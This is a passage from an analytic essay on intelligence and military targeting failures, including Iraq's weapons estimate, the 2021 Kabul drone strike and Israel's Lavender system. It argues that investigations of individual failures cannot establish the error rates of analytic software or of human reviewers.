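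The commission also found that analysts saw more suspicious activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but that satellites had been photographing those sites more often. If lorries visit a site on one day in ten, 50 pictures a year will show them about five times and 100 pictures about ten times, even though the lorries come no more often. Software that bases its alerts on the number of sightings would report a doubling, while dividing the sightings by the number of pictures would give a steady 10%.

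Better reasoning might not have reversed the estimate. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, argued that it would mainly have made the analysts less certain. That would still have been an improvement, because a wrong forecast gets a better Brier score when it is made with less confidence.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because they thought its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The objects the operators took for explosives were probably containers of water.

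Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures. The military had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. If the city had 500,000 cars and one in twenty was a white Corolla, the description would have fitted 25,000 of them. The operators had other reasons for suspecting this car, but once they suspected it, they interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

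The drone's video was accurate but incomplete, and Said's public findings do not blame analytic software for choosing the car. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in the circumstances. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the child, but it could not have shown what was inside the containers. Eight hours of watching had apparently given the team more detail to interpret without leading anyone to question the original suspicion. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as having someone challenge the team's conclusions.

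### Lavender and the disputed reviews

Israel's Lavender system comes closer to software that recommends an answer. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The sources said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

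If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Abraham's sources described mistakes such as marking police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that the target is a man would not catch most of these. The 90% figure also depends on what the army counted as a link to a militant group, and it does not measure how many militants the system missed.

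The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin.

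That article gives the military only partial support. It describes Lavender as producing a percentage score for how likely a person is to be a militant, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. It also reports that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to back up a prediction. Reviews may therefore have been weaker than before even if they took longer than 20 seconds. Outsiders cannot establish the error rate or the usual length of a review without the army's sample or its records of approvals.

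### The cases compared

| Case | What the machine supplied | What people concluded | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An accurate track of a climbing aircraft, and a stray military code on a separate readout | An F-14 was descending to attack | Tool: altitude on the main screens. Check: a look at the adviser's own console |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Databases with the embassy's old address | The building belonged to a procurement agency | Tool: up-to-date records. Check: asking officials who had visited the embassy |
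| Iraq, 2002 | Satellite pictures, taken more often than before | Iraq had active weapons programmes | Tool: sightings per picture. Check: questioning Curveball directly |
| Christmas Day, 2009 | Reports that searches did not bring together | Nobody linked the traveller to the plot | Tool: search that allows for misspellings. Check: one office responsible for each lead |
| Kabul, 2021 | Hours of drone video | An aid worker was preparing a bombing | Tool: perhaps an alert about the child. Check: someone assigned to argue that he was harmless |
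| Lavender, from 2023 | Suspected militants, reportedly about 10% of them wrong | Disputed, but officers reportedly approved many names with little review | Tool: a stricter threshold. Check: examining the evidence on each person |
| Minab, 2026 | An outdated military record; Maven's part is not established | The school was a military site | Tool: a link to the 2019 note. Check: a fresh look at recent pictures |

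The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun these events with one thing changed. A correct database entry would almost certainly have stopped the attack in Belgrade, but the senior officers who reviewed the Vincennes case could not agree on whether the false altitude report mattered.

The cases partly support the argument that analysts know things the software does not. People knew where the Chinese embassy was, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab. But this knowledge did no good because it reached the people choosing the targets too late or not at all. An agency that keeps a human in the loop gains little from its staff's knowledge if that person doesn't have it.

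Lavender is the only case in which the reporting describes software that itself gave many wrong answers. The lack of other cases is weak evidence that software seldom does this, because most of the older systems did not recommend an answer. Cases like that of the chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 may become more common as analysts use newer tools.

### Why failures do not give an error rate

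An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of judgements. Investigations identify some of the mistakes but seldom report the number of judgements. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 assessments with a platform and gets 50 wrong, and makes 200 without it and gets 20 wrong. The error rate is 5% with the platform and 10% without it. But someone who studied only the 70 mistakes would find the platform involved in 71% of them and might want to get rid of it.

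The same problem affects explanations of the errors. Confirmation bias appears in several of the investigations, but analysts who reached correct conclusions may have been just as biased, and nobody holds inquiries into their work. To show that bias raises the risk of error, investigators would also have to look for it in a sample of successful judgements, preferably without knowing which judgements had succeeded.

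Even when the number of judgements is known, it may be unclear which ones to count when calculating an error rate. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reported that the embassy was hit in a strike on the only target the CIA picked in the whole campaign. That gives the agency a failure rate of 100%, but a single attempt is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Tenet instead emphasised that NATO had struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors. Counted against all those strikes, the embassy error represents a fraction of 1%, but most of the targets had come from other organisations using other procedures.

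Known mistakes give at best a minimum error rate. One school among roughly 1,000 targets means at least about 0.1% of that first day's targets were wrong, but the true figure could be much higher. Outsiders learn about a mistake mainly when it kills identifiable people or embarrasses a government. They might never learn of an attack on an empty warehouse that analysts mistook for a missile store.

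Some failures are first recorded as successes. Fogarty notes that the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and that its headquarters confirmed this before learning that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving and was outside its air corridor. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the Kabul strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and spoken to his family and colleagues. If the strike had hit a remote village that journalists could not easily reach, it might still be considered a success.

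Investigations still show how errors happen. One case is enough to prove that several reviewers can approve a target because they all rely on the same wrong record. Investigations can also suggest which errors an agency should plant in its own tests, such as a misspelled name or an outdated address. Those tests would also record the total number of attempts, which the investigations do not.

### The search for bin Laden

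Success stories have the same weakness. Public accounts of the search for Osama bin Laden, whom American forces killed in Pakistan in May 2011, do not identify a step that depended on Palantir's software. They mostly describe years of work to identify and follow a courier, using interrogations, intercepted calls and agents on the ground. Journalists have nonetheless often linked Palantir with the search, and Mark Bowden praised its software in his book about the search, *The Finish* (2012).

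Even if Palantir's software did find a decisive link, one success would not show how reliable its links are. To measure that, the CIA would have to count the searches in which the software pointed to the wrong courier or house, and those in which it found nothing. It would also need to estimate whether analysts would have found the same link with other tools. Lonsdale's claim that the software helped prevent dozens of attacks raises the same questions.

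The final judgement was also uncertain. Before the raid, officials' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was in the house ranged from about 40% to 95%. He was there, but a single event can't show which official was best calibrated. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official at the time, has said he told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. If the house had belonged to somebody else, the raid might now be listed as an intelligence failure, even though the evidence and software would have been the same.
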